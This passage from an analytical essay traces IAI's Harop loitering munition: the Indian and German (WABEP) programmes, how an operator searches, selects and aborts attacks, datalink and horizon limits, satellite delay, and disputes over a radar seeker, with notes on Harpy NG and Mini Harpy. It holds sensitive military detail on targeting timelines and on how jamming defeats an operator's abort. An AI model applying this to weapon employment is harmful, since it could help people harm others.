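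The number of weapons in the Indian deal is also doubtful. Ten Harops for $100 million would be $10 million each, whereas South Korea had paid about $500,000 for each of its original Harpys. A camera, a datalink and twelve years of inflation do not plausibly explain a twentyfold difference in price. IAI describes a Harop "unit" as a set of launchers with a control shelter, so the ten may have been units or systems, each with several weapons, that someone later misreported as ten drones. If a Harop cost twice as much as a Harpy, $100 million would have bought 100 of them, or fewer if the price included shelters, spares and training.

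As far as the record shows, India bought an existing design. No source reports that an Indian requirement changed Harop or that India paid for its development. India was apparently satisfied, since the same reference page lists an order for 54 more in 2019. The 2009 announcement is also one reason to doubt that Harop kept Harpy's radar homing. The 2004 forum text and The Asian Defence both describe a weapon with a radar-homing seeker and a camera, but IAI's description of what it had sold mentions only the camera.

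### Germany pays for an adaptation

In June 2007, at the Paris Air Show, IAI and Rheinmetall signed an agreement to develop a combined reconnaissance and attack system for the German army, with senior officials from both countries' defence ministries present. Two years earlier, Rheinmetall had been competing in Britain with its own weapon against IAI's. In its announcement of the agreement, carried in DefenceTalk's *Reconnaissance and Strike Systems for the German Army* (2007), Rheinmetall described the joint system as a low-risk way to close gaps in the army's equipment "at short notice". This suggests that using an existing Israeli weapon looked quicker and safer than finishing a German one.

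The system was called WABEP, a German abbreviation for a weapon that attacks individual and pinpoint targets from a distance. It paired Harop with the KZO, a small unmanned reconnaissance aircraft that Rheinmetall made for the army. The KZO would find targets for Harop to destroy. By 2009, according to IAI, the German armed forces and defence ministry had approved an operational requirement that used Harop, and the ministry had already paid for some of the work of adapting it, though IAI did not say how much.

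Germany is therefore the only one of the four countries known to have paid IAI or its partner to change Harop. This money cannot have paid for adding the operator to the design, because MBDA had already offered White Hawk in 2005. The German work seems to have mainly involved connecting Harop with the KZO.

Rheinmetall's *Unmanned reconnaissance and target engagement combined* describes the companies' trials, completed in 2011. A twin-engine light aircraft carried the KZO's sensors and radio equipment in place of the real drone. The sensors picked out landmarks, buildings, and stationary and moving targets. A shared computer passed the target data to Harop, which used it to fly to the target. The two ground stations, one for each aircraft, exchanged images and information throughout. Both stations verified the target before the final authorisation to attack, and Rheinmetall wrote that this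 followed the procedure planned for real operations.

This arrangement is stricter than having one operator watch one screen. Splitting the job between two aircraft creates a practical need for a second check, though the arrangement may also reflect German caution about weapons without enough human control. Suppose the KZO finds a missile truck at a crossroads while Harop is 12 km away. At Harpy's speed, Harop takes about four minutes to arrive. A truck doing 40 km/h has gone more than 2.5 km by then, and a different truck may have stopped at the crossroads. Harop's operator would see a truck where he had been told to expect one, but the KZO's operator would know it was the wrong one if he had kept the first truck in view.

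The KZO also carried a radio relay. Rheinmetall wrote that with the KZO linked in, an operator could abort an attack just before impact. The relay probably made this possible, because a direct link to the ground can fail in the last seconds of a long-range dive, as it could have with Cutlass. An army that wanted to be able to abort that late had good reason to buy the relay.

In 2011, Rheinmetall described WABEP as the army's next unmanned aircraft system, and a demonstration phase with German soldiers was already under way. The army never bought the system. It is unclear why, even from the available parliamentary record. The closest document in it is *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, the German government's answer to questions from members of the AfD party. In their introduction, the questioners note that the Bundestag, the German parliament, decided only in spring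 2022 to allow armed drones, beginning with the Heron TP, a large reusable aircraft that IAI also makes.

Money is at least as plausible an explanation for the end of WABEP as German politicians' objections to armed drones. The government was shrinking its armed forces in 2011 and suspended conscription that July, which made it a bad time to ask for a new type of weapon. The objections may well have made a purchase harder, since a weapon that looks and flies like a drone would have been difficult to keep out of that argument. But the ministry had approved the requirement and spent money on it well before the Bundestag's decision, and Harop could also have passed as a missile because it never comes back. WABEP required two ground stations to check a target before an attack, so if politics did end the project, operator control was evidently not enough to save it.

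## 2009: how a Harop operator finds a target, attacks it or calls the attack off

In the German trials, two crews verified each target, but Harop normally needs only one operator. IAI described the operator's job when it announced the $100 million sale in 2009 and has reworded that description several times since. The later versions give nearly the same mission sequence but are less clear about how the operator and the weapon divide the work.

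### The aircraft, the cameras and the control shelter

Harop looks like a stretched Harpy. Defense Update lists the main differences as extensions to the outer wings, a longer nose and a canard, which is a small wing near the front. By Watts and Bode's figures, the wingspan grew from about 2.4 m to 3 m. The wings fold so the aircraft fits into a canister. According to FlightGlobal, the website of Flight International, Harop is 2.5 m long and has a heavy-fuel engine that drives a propeller at the back. The *Harop* entry in Fenix Insight's munitions database adds that a solid-fuel rocket launches it and then drops away. Its weight is uncertain. Watts and Bode give 135 kg, but FlightGlobal gives the same figure for Harpy, so somebody may have copied one weapon's weight for the other.

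The camera unit combines an infrared camera, which shows heat and works at night, with a colour video camera. IAI advertises that the unit covers a full hemisphere, which presumably means the operator can point it in any direction around and below the aircraft. He cannot see the whole hemisphere at once.

The operator works in the mission control shelter, the cabin that IAI supplies with each set of launchers. *Israel Aerospace Industries unveils 'suicide' drone*, a 2015 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, mentions three command trailers in each battery. Harop and Harpy share their canisters, control stations and most of their training and logistics, according to *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article in The Aviationist that IAI helped to prepare. An army that already owned Harpy could therefore add Harop fairly easily, which must have helped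 IAI sell it to existing customers.

### From the launch to the choice of a target

Suppose an army believes a missile truck is hiding somewhere in a 10 by 10 km area, about 100 km from its Harop launchers.

A commander decides to launch, and the crew programs the area where the weapons will circle. People have chosen the place, the time and the number of weapons, but not yet a target. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, an article sponsored by IAI, calls this "shoot first and then seek a target". Up to this point the mission is the same as Harpy's.

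Harop then flies to the holding area by itself, which takes about half an hour at Harpy's speed of 185 km/h. The operator checks its position and status from time to time but does not steer. If several Harops are in the air, he picks one to search with and monitors the others without studying their pictures.

The operator now directs the chosen Harop towards the place he wants to search and watches the video. This can be slow. If each picture covers a square 300 m across, he needs about 1,100 pictures to cover the area, which takes an hour and a half at five seconds each. In that time the truck could easily move from a part he has not searched into one he has. A wider picture saves time but makes the truck look smaller and harder to tell from a fuel tanker, the mistake that crews made over Iraq in 1991. Naval News makes a related point when it advertises IAI's smaller Mini Harpy, whose radar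 seeker can direct its camera to a signal so that users need not search "through a straw".

IAI's claim that Harop needs no prior intelligence is therefore true only in a limited sense. Harop can take off before the operator knows the target's position, but any information that narrows the search saves a lot of time.

When the operator finds the truck, he selects it on the video and starts the attack. Watts and Bode quote an earlier version of IAI's product page to this effect, and The Aviationist gives the same order of events. Harpy's crew never makes this decision. Harop's operator has looked at the particular object the weapon will hit, minutes or seconds before impact, and has judged that it is a missile truck.

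### The dive and the abort

After the operator selects a target, Harop steers itself towards it. It "tracks the target and then dives on it", according to the page that Watts and Bode quote. IAI has not published how its tracker works. A typical video tracker compares each new picture with the last one, finds the marked object again and steers to keep it in the centre. It can do this without recognising what the object is. If the target is a truck that drives behind a building or close to a similar vehicle, such a tracker can lose it or follow the wrong vehicle, so the operator still has a reason to watch.

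Harop can approach from any direction and dive at any angle from flat to vertical. Steep dives are useful in towns. For example, to hit a truck parked 10 m behind a 20 m tall building, a Harop coming over the roof has to dive at more than 63 degrees. IAI's 2009 announcement does not specify whether the operator or the software chooses the angle.

The warhead explodes on impact. The Aviationist reports a circular error probable of less than 1 m, so at least half of all hits should land within a metre of the aim point. *Israel unveils new version of the Harop suicide drone*, in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, gives 5 m, and either would be accurate enough to hit a truck.

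Until then the operator can abort the attack, and Harop climbs away and goes back to circling. He can restart the attack later or choose another target. Harpy can abort only because a radar has gone silent, whereas a Harop operator can abort because a bus has stopped next to the truck, the truck turns out to be a tanker, or his commander has changed his mind.

An operator can call off an attack but cannot land the Harop afterwards. IAI left out landing gear and a parachute, which would have added weight and cost, and fitted simple wheels only to prototypes that its engineers wanted to recover. If the operator calls off an attack when little fuel is left, the Harop will be lost whether or not it hits anything. This could tempt an operator to accept a doubtful target towards the end of a mission, though there is no public evidence that any operator has done so.

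The explosion destroys the first Harop's camera, so its last picture shows the truck just before the explosion. The operator can then send a second Harop to look at the result. If the truck has survived, the operator can order the second Harop to attack it.

In 2009 IAI repeatedly explained the abort as a way to avoid collateral damage, and it advertised Harop for urban warfare and counter-terrorism. The 1999 and 2000 reports on its plans mention neither civilians nor towns. So by 2009 the company was clearly using concern for bystanders to sell the weapon, although the announcement does not mention the law, which can also require an attacker to cancel an attack. The commercial and humanitarian reasons are hard to separate, because an army that cannot risk hitting bystanders has little use for Harpy in a city but might buy a weapon that lets the operator abort.

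Globes reported in 2015 that IAI had produced Harop "at the request of a foreign customer". If this refers to the original design, it is the most direct evidence that IAI developed Harop for an export customer. But Globes also presented the ability to abort an attack as a prominent feature of an "upgraded version", although IAI had already been advertising that ability for six years. The customer may have asked only for the upgrade.

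### Six hours or nine, 15 kg or 23

Published figures for Harop's endurance differ. FlightGlobal and Fenix Insight give six hours, and IAI's 2015 release, carried in Israel Defense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions*, gives a search time of up to six hours. The Aviationist in 2022 and IAI's current documents give nine hours.

Harop's flight time probably rose from six hours to nine because IAI improved the aircraft, so a Harop delivered around 2010 probably had six. The Aviationist lists longer loitering among the advances of Harpy NG, the newer radar hunter, which has the same wing shape as Harop and also flies for nine hours. The nine hours don't seem to combine six hours of searching with three hours of flying to the area, because IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a two-page brochure dated October 2025, gives Harop all nine hours to look for targets.

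The warhead weighs 23 kg according to FlightGlobal, Al Jundi and StrategyPage (2009). FlightGlobal and StrategyPage may well have had the same source, since both convert the weight to 51 pounds. The Aviationist and Globes give 15 kg, Fenix Insight gives 15.2 kg and some other references give 16 kg. These figures are close enough that they probably all refer to the same warhead. They seem more reliable for the current weapon, since The Aviationist had IAI's help and Fenix Insight specialises in munitions. The 23 kg figure may come from an early version, or may include parts of the warhead section other than the explosive charge and its casing.

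Even at 23 kg, Harop's warhead is lighter than Harpy's, which weighs 32 kg. Harop can use a smaller charge because blast weakens quickly with distance, so a small charge that explodes against a truck damages it more than a larger one that explodes several metres away.

The two range figures that differ most, 1,000 km and 200 km, measure different things. Harop can fly about 1,000 km, but its two-way datalink reaches only about 200 km, according to The Aviationist. Beyond that, an operator at the launch site would get no video unless something relayed it.

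Like Cutlass, a six-hour Harop flying at 185 km/h would have little more than half an hour left to search after travelling the full 1,000 km. Defense Update describes Harop as loitering "for hours" at more than 1,000 km, which would need either the nine-hour version or a higher cruising speed. At 200 km, a six-hour Harop would have nearly five hours to search and a nine-hour one nearly eight.

Some of these numbers may have come from Cutlass, the 1999 proposal, which has the same 1,000 km and six-hour figures. StrategyPage also gives Harop the 150 km link and built-in relays that Defense Update attributes only to Cutlass. If Harop does have relays, connecting an operator with a weapon 1,000 km away would take four of them, spaced 200 km apart.

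The Netherlands, which is buying Harop for its navy, seems to expect a range of more than 200 km. In the Tweede Kamer's *Materieelprojecten* (2024), a letter to the Dutch parliament, the state secretary for defence asked for a weapon with a range of several hundred kilometres and named Harop as the only sufficiently developed system that met the requirement. An operator on a ship or on land would locate targets through Harop's cameras. The ministry may be counting 200 km as several hundred, or it may be planning to extend the link. A second control station ashore could extend it if the ship could hand over control, but the letter does not mention a handover.

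### Why the operator can lose sight of the dive

A direct link also depends on height, because the curve of the earth blocks it at long range, as it would have with Cutlass. For an antenna at ground level, the greatest distance is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 √h

where d is in kilometres and h is the aircraft's height in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downwards and lets them reach a little further than light would. For a 200 km link, √h has to be 200 / 4.12, or about 48.5, so Harop needs a height of about 2,400 m. Putting the station's antenna on a 20 m mast lowers this to around 1,900 m, while hills can raise it a lot.

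Al Jundi gives Harop's ceiling as 4,600 m, which is high enough for a direct link to reach about 280 km. But Harop's camera also has to see the ground, so it may have to fly below the clouds, which Naval News advertises it can do. With cloud at 1,000 m, a direct link would reach only about 130 km.

The dive is again the larger problem, because it ends below the height the link needs. At 417 km/h, the top speed Al Jundi gives, Harop covers 116 m a second. The table shows how long it would fly without contact before impact, assuming flat ground, a constant speed and no relay.

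| Distance from the station | Minimum height for the link | Time without contact, vertical dive | Time without contact, 30-degree dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 150 m | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| 100 km | 590 m | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 150 km | 1,330 m | 11 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 200 km | 2,360 m | 20 seconds | 41 seconds |

IAI wrote in 2009 that the operator monitors the attack until Harop hits the target. With a direct link, the operator can watch almost until impact at 50 km, but not at 200 km, where a Harop that starts its dive from just above the minimum height for contact loses the link almost immediately. The operator needs a relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft circling above, to watch the end of a distant attack.

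The same difficulty is worse for ships. The Aviationist explains that there are no relays at sea to pass on the signal and that the ship sending it is moving. When IAI (2017) launched a naval Harop, it listed changes to the communication channel among the few technical adjustments. If every Harop contained a relay, as StrategyPage reported, the lack of relays at sea would be much less of a problem. This is a reason to doubt that IAI carried the Cutlass arrangement over to Harop.

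### What a satellite link would change

FlightGlobal reports that Harop has a satellite datalink, which would let the operator select targets throughout the flight. Al Jundi also mentions satellites, but confusedly describes the camera as communicating with them. IAI's 2009 and 2017 announcements and its 2025 brochure do not mention a satellite link, and The Aviationist describes only the 200 km link. It seems unlikely that every Harop has a satellite link. Perhaps IAI offers it as an option or has fitted it for particular customers.

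A satellite would largely remove the horizon problem, because the weapon's signal would go up instead of along the ground, but it would also add a delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator, is about 36,000 km up, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down. The video makes this trip to reach the operator, and the operator's command makes it again to reach Harop, so at least 0.48 seconds pass between an event in front of the camera and the weapon's response. A Harop flying at 116 m/s covers about 55 m in that time.

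This is the minimum distance, and it rises to about 170 m if the operator's reaction and the video processing add one second. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves more than 16 m over the whole delay. An operator steering by hand would always be aiming at a place the truck had already left, and each correction would arrive after the error had changed, so he could not reliably hit within one metre or even five.

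The direct link has almost no transmission delay, since a signal crosses 200 km in less than a thousandth of a second. But the operator reacts no faster, and at longer distances he may have no link in the last seconds. So the final part of the dive depends on automatic tracking with either kind of link. The tracker is in the weapon, so it gets its picture immediately and can correct the course many times a second. The operator only has to choose whether to let the attack continue or stop it.

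He also has to make that choice early enough for Harop to pull out of the dive. IAI has not published how tightly Harop can turn. If it can pull about three times the force of gravity, its turning radius at 116 m/s is around 460 m. It would need about that much height to level out from a vertical dive, so the pull-out would have to begin about four seconds before impact. From a 30-degree dive it would lose only about 60 m, so the pull-out could begin as late as roughly one second before impact. A steep dive can reach behind the building, but it leaves the operator less time to react if somebody walks out of the door.

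In a vertical dive 100 km from the station, the link fails about five seconds before impact, only a second before it would be too late for Harop to pull out anyway. At 200 km, in a dive from the full 4,600 m, the operator has contact for about 19 seconds and can do nothing for the remaining 20.

### If the link fails

No public document explains what Harop does when it loses contact with its operator. IAI comes closest in the 2025 brochure, where it writes that Harop overcomes "challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". GNSS means satellite navigation, such as GPS. Jamming it prevents a drone from working out its position but does not interrupt the video or the operator's commands, so Harop could be immune to GNSS jamming and still lose its datalink.

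IAI also sells equipment that exploits this weakness. The Dutch ministry is buying jammers from IAI along with Harop, and told parliament in the same 2024 letter that the jammers could break the connection between attacking drones and their operators.

If the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, Harop could keep circling until the link returns, fly to a place with better reception, or destroy itself over an area designated by its crew, as Harpy does when it finds no radar. Watts and Bode report that crews can program Harpy NG to attack another target or crash in a set area if it cannot find its assigned target. Harop could in principle have a similar back-up, such as a bunker whose coordinates the crew chose before launch. A person would still have selected the bunker but could no longer check who was near it.

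If Harop loses contact with its operator after the dive has begun, it probably carries on. If it broke off whenever it lost contact, it could rarely complete a long-range attack without a relay, because the horizon would block the signal each time. This is an inference from the geometry, and IAI may have a different rule for jamming than for an expected loss of signal. But if the inference is right, an enemy who jams the link during the dive prevents the operator from calling off the attack but does not save the truck.

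Harop doesn't attack the truck until the operator selects it, but after that it hits the truck unless he calls the attack off. This second stage resembles having an operator on the loop. Harop still counts as an in-the-loop weapon because a person selected the truck before the dive started, just as a person firing a rifle chooses the target even though the bullet can't be recalled.

### From selecting targets to supervising Harop

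That conclusion depends on the operator having selected or approved the target, and IAI has not always been clear about this. Its 2009 announcement attributed most of the actions to Harop itself, saying that the weapon "searches, detects, attacks and hits" targets. It also said that an operator in the control shelter could engage a target or abort an attack in real time. IAI used almost the same words in 2017.

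Flight International described the operator's role differently in two reports. In its 2009 report on Germany, it wrote that the operator was there in case he had to abort an attack. In a report on India's planned purchase, it wrote that he could "approve engagements or abort attacks", which lets him give permission as well as veto. Both descriptions seem to paraphrase the same sentence from IAI.

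The product page that Watts and Bode found online in January 2023 was much more definite. According to the page, the operator directed Harop to the target area, selected a target on the video and attacked it. Harop took over only for the tracking and the dive.

By October 2025 this had changed. According to the new brochure, Harop itself searches with its camera, finds and identifies targets, and can "plan an attack route" before it strikes. "Remote human-in-the-loop mission control" supervises the weapon, and the attack "may be aborted if required". IAI's current product page also describes Harop as locating and identifying targets, but doesn't mention an operator.

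The new wording could be careless. Manufacturers often write as if the weapon did everything, much as IAI did in 2009, and "Harop" may mean the whole system, including the operator in the shelter. But "identify" and "plan an attack route" are new, and software could do both far better in 2025 than in 2009. IAI may have added a program that marks likely targets on the screen and proposes an approach, leaving the operator to accept or reject them. This would help an operator who otherwise has to look through 1,100 pictures.

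The words "supervised" and "may be aborted" could also mean that Harop can now attack what it has identified unless the operator stops it. But the same brochure lists "Man-in-the-loop attack" among Harop's features and uses "autonomous" only for "platform operation", which most naturally means flying. IAI advertises Mini Harpy with a choice between an operator in the loop and "Fully Autonomous" operation, so it would probably also advertise Harop's ability to attack by itself using its camera if Harop had one.

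The Dutch letters support the same conclusion. The 2024 letter says the operator locates the target through the cameras, and promises that decisions to attack will always be under meaningful human control. It probably describes the standard Harop as IAI was offering it a year before the new brochure, because the ministry is buying the weapon off the shelf. In the Tweede Kamer's *Materieelprojecten* (2025), the ministry expected the first weapons in early 2027 and stressed that it wanted fully developed products. However, a minister has an obvious reason to reassure parliament, and the promise concerns how Dutch forces will use the weapon, not everything it can do.

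"In the loop" therefore still seems to be the right description, though on weaker evidence than in early 2023. Watts and Bode warn that public information on loitering munitions has gaps, and that a weapon may have autonomous functions that its users never switch on. To settle the question for Harop, IAI would have to publish what the weapon does after it has identified a truck and the operator has not responded. The operator is in the loop if it keeps circling but on the loop if it dives, regardless of how the brochure describes his role.

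Even if Harop waits for the operator's approval, his work may have changed. In 2009 he had to find and identify the truck himself. If software now finds it, labels it and draws the route, he only has to agree. He may do this more accurately because he no longer spends an hour and a half staring at fields, or he may come to accept whatever the software marks. Both the 2009 arrangement and the software-assisted one have an operator in the loop, and IAI's brochure does not specify which one a customer gets.

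## 2009 to 2019: whether Harop can still home on radar by itself

Sources disagree about whether the Harop that IAI sells finds targets only with its camera or also keeps Harpy's anti-radiation seeker. A Harop with only a camera needs an operator to pick out targets. If it also had the seeker, the crew could choose before launch whether to use an operator or let it hunt radars unsupervised.

In *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Aviram (2025) explains that a camera seeker needs a person's help until it locks on to the target, while a radar-homing seeker needs none. He therefore considers a datalink necessary for camera-guided loitering munitions and optional for the rest, though he expects better target-recognition software to remove this difference.

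A radar seeker makes full autonomy possible, but a designer could still make the weapon wait for an operator's permission before every dive. So even proof that Harop has the seeker would not show that it can attack without an operator.

### Who reported two seekers

When IAI first showed Harop in public, in February 2009, at least two publications reported that it could home on radar. Defense Update wrote that Harop "augments the Harpy's RF [radio-frequency] seeker with an electro-optical sensor". The journalist Bill Sweetman wrote on Aviation Week's blog that the camera came "in addition to its anti-radar homing system". The Asian Defence (2009) reposted his item.

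In a 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets without human help after launch: Harpy, Harop, the newer radar-homing Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K from another Israeli company, Aeronautics. They said that all but the original Harpy also had an operator-controlled mode, and thought that crews kept the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

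SIPRI starred any entry in its tables for which it had found conflicting information. Harop's entry has no star, so according to the key, readers can consider it "reasonably trustworthy".

### What IAI has written

IAI's own descriptions of Harop mention only cameras, from the June 2009 sale announcement that Seed Daily carried to the October 2025 brochure. AIN's *HAROP loiters with intent* (2009), a report from the Paris Air Show, describes a camera turret in the nose.

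These omissions alone would prove little, since a company may leave a military sensor out of its advertising. But IAI advertises both radar homing and autonomy for Harpy, and a second seeker would have helped to sell Harop. In February 2008 FlightGlobal presented Harop as a weapon for suppressing air defences, the job for which radar homing is most useful, but mentioned only the camera. It added that IAI still offered Harpy as the basic model.

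Sources close to IAI also write that the camera replaced the radar seeker. The Aviationist, which had the company's help, reports that Harop "swapped" the seeker for a camera and full autonomy for an operator. Naval News, in an article sponsored by IAI, and Oakley, in *Transforming Aerial Strike and Defense*, write that Harop carries a camera "instead of" the radio-frequency seeker. These two articles share whole sentences, so they count as one source, presumably IAI. Aviram also lists only a camera for Harop, but his table is careless, giving Harpy's take-off weight as 32 kg, which is the weight of the warhead.

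IAI's claim that Mini Harpy is the only loitering munition with both seekers is further evidence against a dual-seeker Harop. A Naval News article also rules out a dual-seeker Harop, although its description of Mini Harpy as the "first and only tactical loitering munition" with both could, on its own, leave room for a larger weapon such as Harop.

### How the claim spread

The two reports of February 2009 are not independent. Both list Harop's differences from Harpy as outer wing extensions, a longer nose and a "canard foreplane", in that order, and both then mention its launch from "a vehicle-mounted container". Either one writer used the other's text or both used a third text. Neither report gives a source for what it says about the seekers. The image in IAI's presentation could have shown Sweetman the longer nose, but it is unlikely to have shown what was inside.

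By July 2009 StrategyPage was describing "two modes of guidance", one that homes on radio emissions and one in which an operator selects targets with the camera. Its item also repeats what Defense Update reported about the wing extensions, nose and foreplane, the billion-dollar Indian procurement programme and the story of White Hawk.

A profile by Airforce Technology seems to derive from the same text. Defense Update had written that Harop could "spot target as they are exposed before activation and attack them immediately". In the Airforce Technology version, Harop "strikes the spot target immediately before its activation", which turns the verb "spot" into a description of the target. The profile also refers to "the electro-optical sensor of the RF seeker", which merges two devices into one.

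DefenseMirror's *India To Procure 15 Israeli HAROP Drones* also says Harop has a fully autonomous radar-homing mode. It says the drone returns to base and lands if it doesn't attack, but IAI built Harop without landing gear.

SIPRI's classification rests on similar material. Boulanin and Verbruggen support the claim that Harop has two modes with a 2016 article in Israel Defense, Defense Update's page on the original Harpy and an entry on GlobalSecurity, an American reference website. None of these is an IAI document. The Harpy page probably dates from about 2006, before IAI had shown Harop in public, so it is poor evidence of what the company was delivering ten years later. They cite a 2015 chapter by Paul Scharre for the list of four autonomous weapons, and a newspaper report on Harpy NG for part of their account of an autonomous attack.

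Their table also lists Harop's development as complete and gives the year 2005, which is also the year of Turkey's doubtful launch order. FlightGlobal in 2008 and Defense Update in 2009 both wrote that IAI was still developing the weapon, so the entry should have been starred.

### A design that probably changed

The most likely explanation is that the claim was true of an earlier design and writers kept repeating it after IAI changed its mind. Flight International reported the plan for a dual sensor in about 2000, and Egozi and the 2004 forum text later described weapons with one. By 2008, the reports that seem to come most directly from IAI mentioned only the camera. Sweetman and Defense Update may have added what they knew of the older plan to their accounts of the new weapon.

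IAI could have had good reasons to drop the radar seeker. Some of its most likely customers already owned Harpys for attacking radars, and a second seeker adds weight and cost to a weapon that destroys itself. A camera turret also takes up space in the nose, where a forward-looking antenna works best. Space cannot be the whole explanation, because IAI later fitted both seekers into Mini Harpy, which weighs about a third as much, although electronics had improved for another ten years by then.

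Some customers may have received Harops with both seekers. The German defence ministry paid to adapt the weapon, and IAI had earlier offered Harpy both with and without a datalink. SIPRI counted five users of Harop by 2017, and their versions may well differ. But no known contract or brochure describes a dual-seeker Harop, and IAI could hardly call Mini Harpy unique if it still sold one.

Footage of a Harop hitting a radar would not prove that it can home on radar by itself, because an operator could have seen the antenna on the screen and selected it. An engineer could examine the wreckage of several Harops for the antennas and receivers that radar homing needs, and a technical manual would be even better evidence. Without such evidence the question stays open, but the standard Harop probably has no radar seeker and so can't home on radar as Harpy does.

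### Harpy NG, the radar hunter in Harop's airframe

In February 2016, at the Singapore Airshow, IAI announced Harpy NG (New Generation). The two main changes from Harpy were a radar seeker that covers much lower frequencies and the use of the "more advanced airframe of its stablemate", Harop. According to the company, this gave Harpy NG a longer loitering time, a longer range and a higher ceiling, and let it share maintenance and training with Harop.

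Lower frequencies are difficult for a small weapon. An antenna finds the direction of a signal less precisely as the wavelength grows, and the width of its beam is roughly

θ ≈ 70 λ / D

where θ is in degrees, λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the antenna. Many radars that guide missiles transmit at around 10 GHz, which is a wavelength of 3 cm. An antenna 30 cm wide then has a beam of about 7 degrees. Long-range search radars often work at around 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 30 cm and the same antenna has a beam of about 70 degrees. Practical seekers compare the signals from several antennas and do much better than this, but the tenfold disadvantage remains. IAI therefore probably had to redesign the receiver and antennas rather than just add new signals to the library. It has not published the details.

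Ynetnews, the website of an Israeli newspaper, reported that development took more than two years. It said Harpy NG can fly for about nine hours at an average speed of 120 km/h and weighs 160 kg in total, with a 15 kg warhead. A battery has three launchers with 12 weapons each, for a total of 36, compared with 54 in an original Harpy battery.

Some of these figures support IAI's account of a shared airframe. According to Ynetnews, Harpy NG's nine hours was 40 per cent more than "the previous model" could manage, or about 6.4 hours for the earlier model. That is close to Harop's original six hours and far from the two hours of loitering that Boulanin and Verbruggen list for Harpy. Ynetnews also gives the 15 kg warhead as typical of earlier models in the family, although Harpy's weighs 32 kg. Whoever briefed the reporter seems to have been comparing Harpy NG with Harop.

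The longer flight makes it harder for a radar crew to escape by switching off its radar. At 120 km/h, a Harpy NG takes about an hour and 40 minutes to reach a patrol area 200 km away and can then circle for more than seven hours. The crew would have to keep its radar off for all of that time, and the attacker could send another wave afterwards.

Crews can also program several attack scenarios, for example with a missile-guidance radar as the primary target and a search radar as the backup. This gives them more control over the weapon, but they must still make every decision before launch.

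Boulanin and Verbruggen nonetheless credit Harpy NG with an operator-controlled mode. IAI's announcement makes this doubtful. In it, the company also introduced Green Dragon, a small camera-guided munition, and described its operator's control panel, datalink and "abort and go around" function, but mentioned no such features for Harpy NG. An optional datalink would not be surprising, since IAI had offered one for Harpy years earlier, but without a camera it would only let an operator assign radars as targets, not see them.

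Harpy NG is also weak evidence that Harop has no radar seeker. If Harop already had one, IAI could have improved it and sold the result as a better Harop. Instead, IAI launched a separate weapon under the Harpy name. It may have done this for commercial reasons, since Harpy was the established name for radar hunting, but having two models makes more sense if each has only one seeker.

The Harpy that IAI sells today may well be Harpy NG under the shorter name. The Aviationist writes that Harpy "has now evolved" into the newer version, and IAI's advertising says the current Harpy has wide frequency coverage and extended loitering.

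### How Mini Harpy combines the two methods

IAI eventually put both seekers into one weapon, Mini Harpy, which it announced in February 2019. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gives its weight as 45 kg, its range as 100 km and its endurance as two hours. The warhead is a shaped charge of about 8 kg, which concentrates the explosion to pierce armour. According to The Aviationist, the airframe is an enlarged version of Green Dragon's rather than a smaller version of Harpy's.

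IAI's later figures for Mini Harpy are less favourable. A brochure dated September 2025 lists a weight of 50 kg, a 7 kg warhead and an endurance of only one hour, while IAI's product page lists at least 80 minutes. The extra weight may have reduced the flying time, or the company may have measured endurance under harder conditions. If Mini Harpy flies 100 km at the brochure's speed of 200 knots (370 km/h), it arrives after 16 minutes and can wait for about three quarters of an hour. A Harop with nine hours of endurance can wait nearly eight hours at twice that distance, so Mini Harpy is not a replacement for it.

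According to Oakley, the radio sensor scans in every direction, even through cloud, fog and trees, and compares the signals it receives with those of suspected targets. When it finds a signal of interest, it directs the camera to the source, which IAI calls cueing, so that the operator can inspect the most important targets.

The earlier case of a truck-mounted radar that transmits for 30 seconds shows how much time it saves. Suppose a Mini Harpy is 5 km away at a height of 1,000 m, and its radio sensor is accurate to within one degree in every direction, although IAI has not published the real figure. The radar is then within a strip about 180 m wide and 900 m long, because the shallow viewing angle stretches the error along the ground. If each camera picture covers 300 m, as in the Harop search, the operator needs about four pictures instead of 1,100. If he spends five seconds on each,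 he finds the truck in about 20 seconds.

If the computer needed five seconds to match the signal, the operator has the truck on his screen at second 25, just before the radar switches off. Mini Harpy has been flying towards the truck since second 5 and can reach it at about second 54. Harpy would have aborted at second 30, but Mini Harpy's camera can follow the truck even if it starts to drive away. The operator has perhaps 20 to 25 seconds to decide whether to attack, which is enough time to notice a bus.

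Each sensor also provides a check on the other. A decoy transmitter on a pole may fool the radio sensor, but it doesn't look like a missile radar. A truck that could be a fuel tanker in an infrared picture is much easier to identify if an air-defence signal is coming from its roof. This cross-checking would not have helped much against the Scud launchers of 1991, which transmitted almost nothing.

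It is less clear how much Mini Harpy can do without its operator. IAI offers full autonomy as an option. According to The Aviationist, the weapon can target radars autonomously with its radio seeker but needs an operator to attack non-emitting targets with its camera. The Aviationist also says that in both cases the operator can break off the attack at any stage and return the weapon to circling. An attack on a radar would then have an operator on the loop, provided that the datalink worked and somebody was watching. It would be fully autonomous only if nobody could intervene, which may be what IAI means by full autonomy.

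The 2025 brochure goes further and advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". Taken literally, this would include trucks that do not transmit, which software would have to pick out from the video. But the same brochure also lists a man in the loop as a way to avoid collateral damage. IAI may mean only that Mini Harpy can attack every type of target by one method or the other.

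The combination found buyers quickly. IAI told Shephard's *Aero India 2019* (2019) that Mini Harpy already had more than one launch customer.

### Two methods on sale at once

By 2019 IAI had a range of loitering munitions in which the presence of an operator depended mainly on the sensor.

| Weapon | Seeker | Who selects the target | Warhead | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (first flew in 1989) | Radar-homing | The weapon | 32 kg | About 2 hours of loitering |
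| Harop (shown in 2009) | Camera; radar homing disputed | An operator | Probably about 15 kg | 6 hours, later 9 |
| Harpy NG (2016) | Radar-homing | The weapon | 15 kg | About 9 hours |
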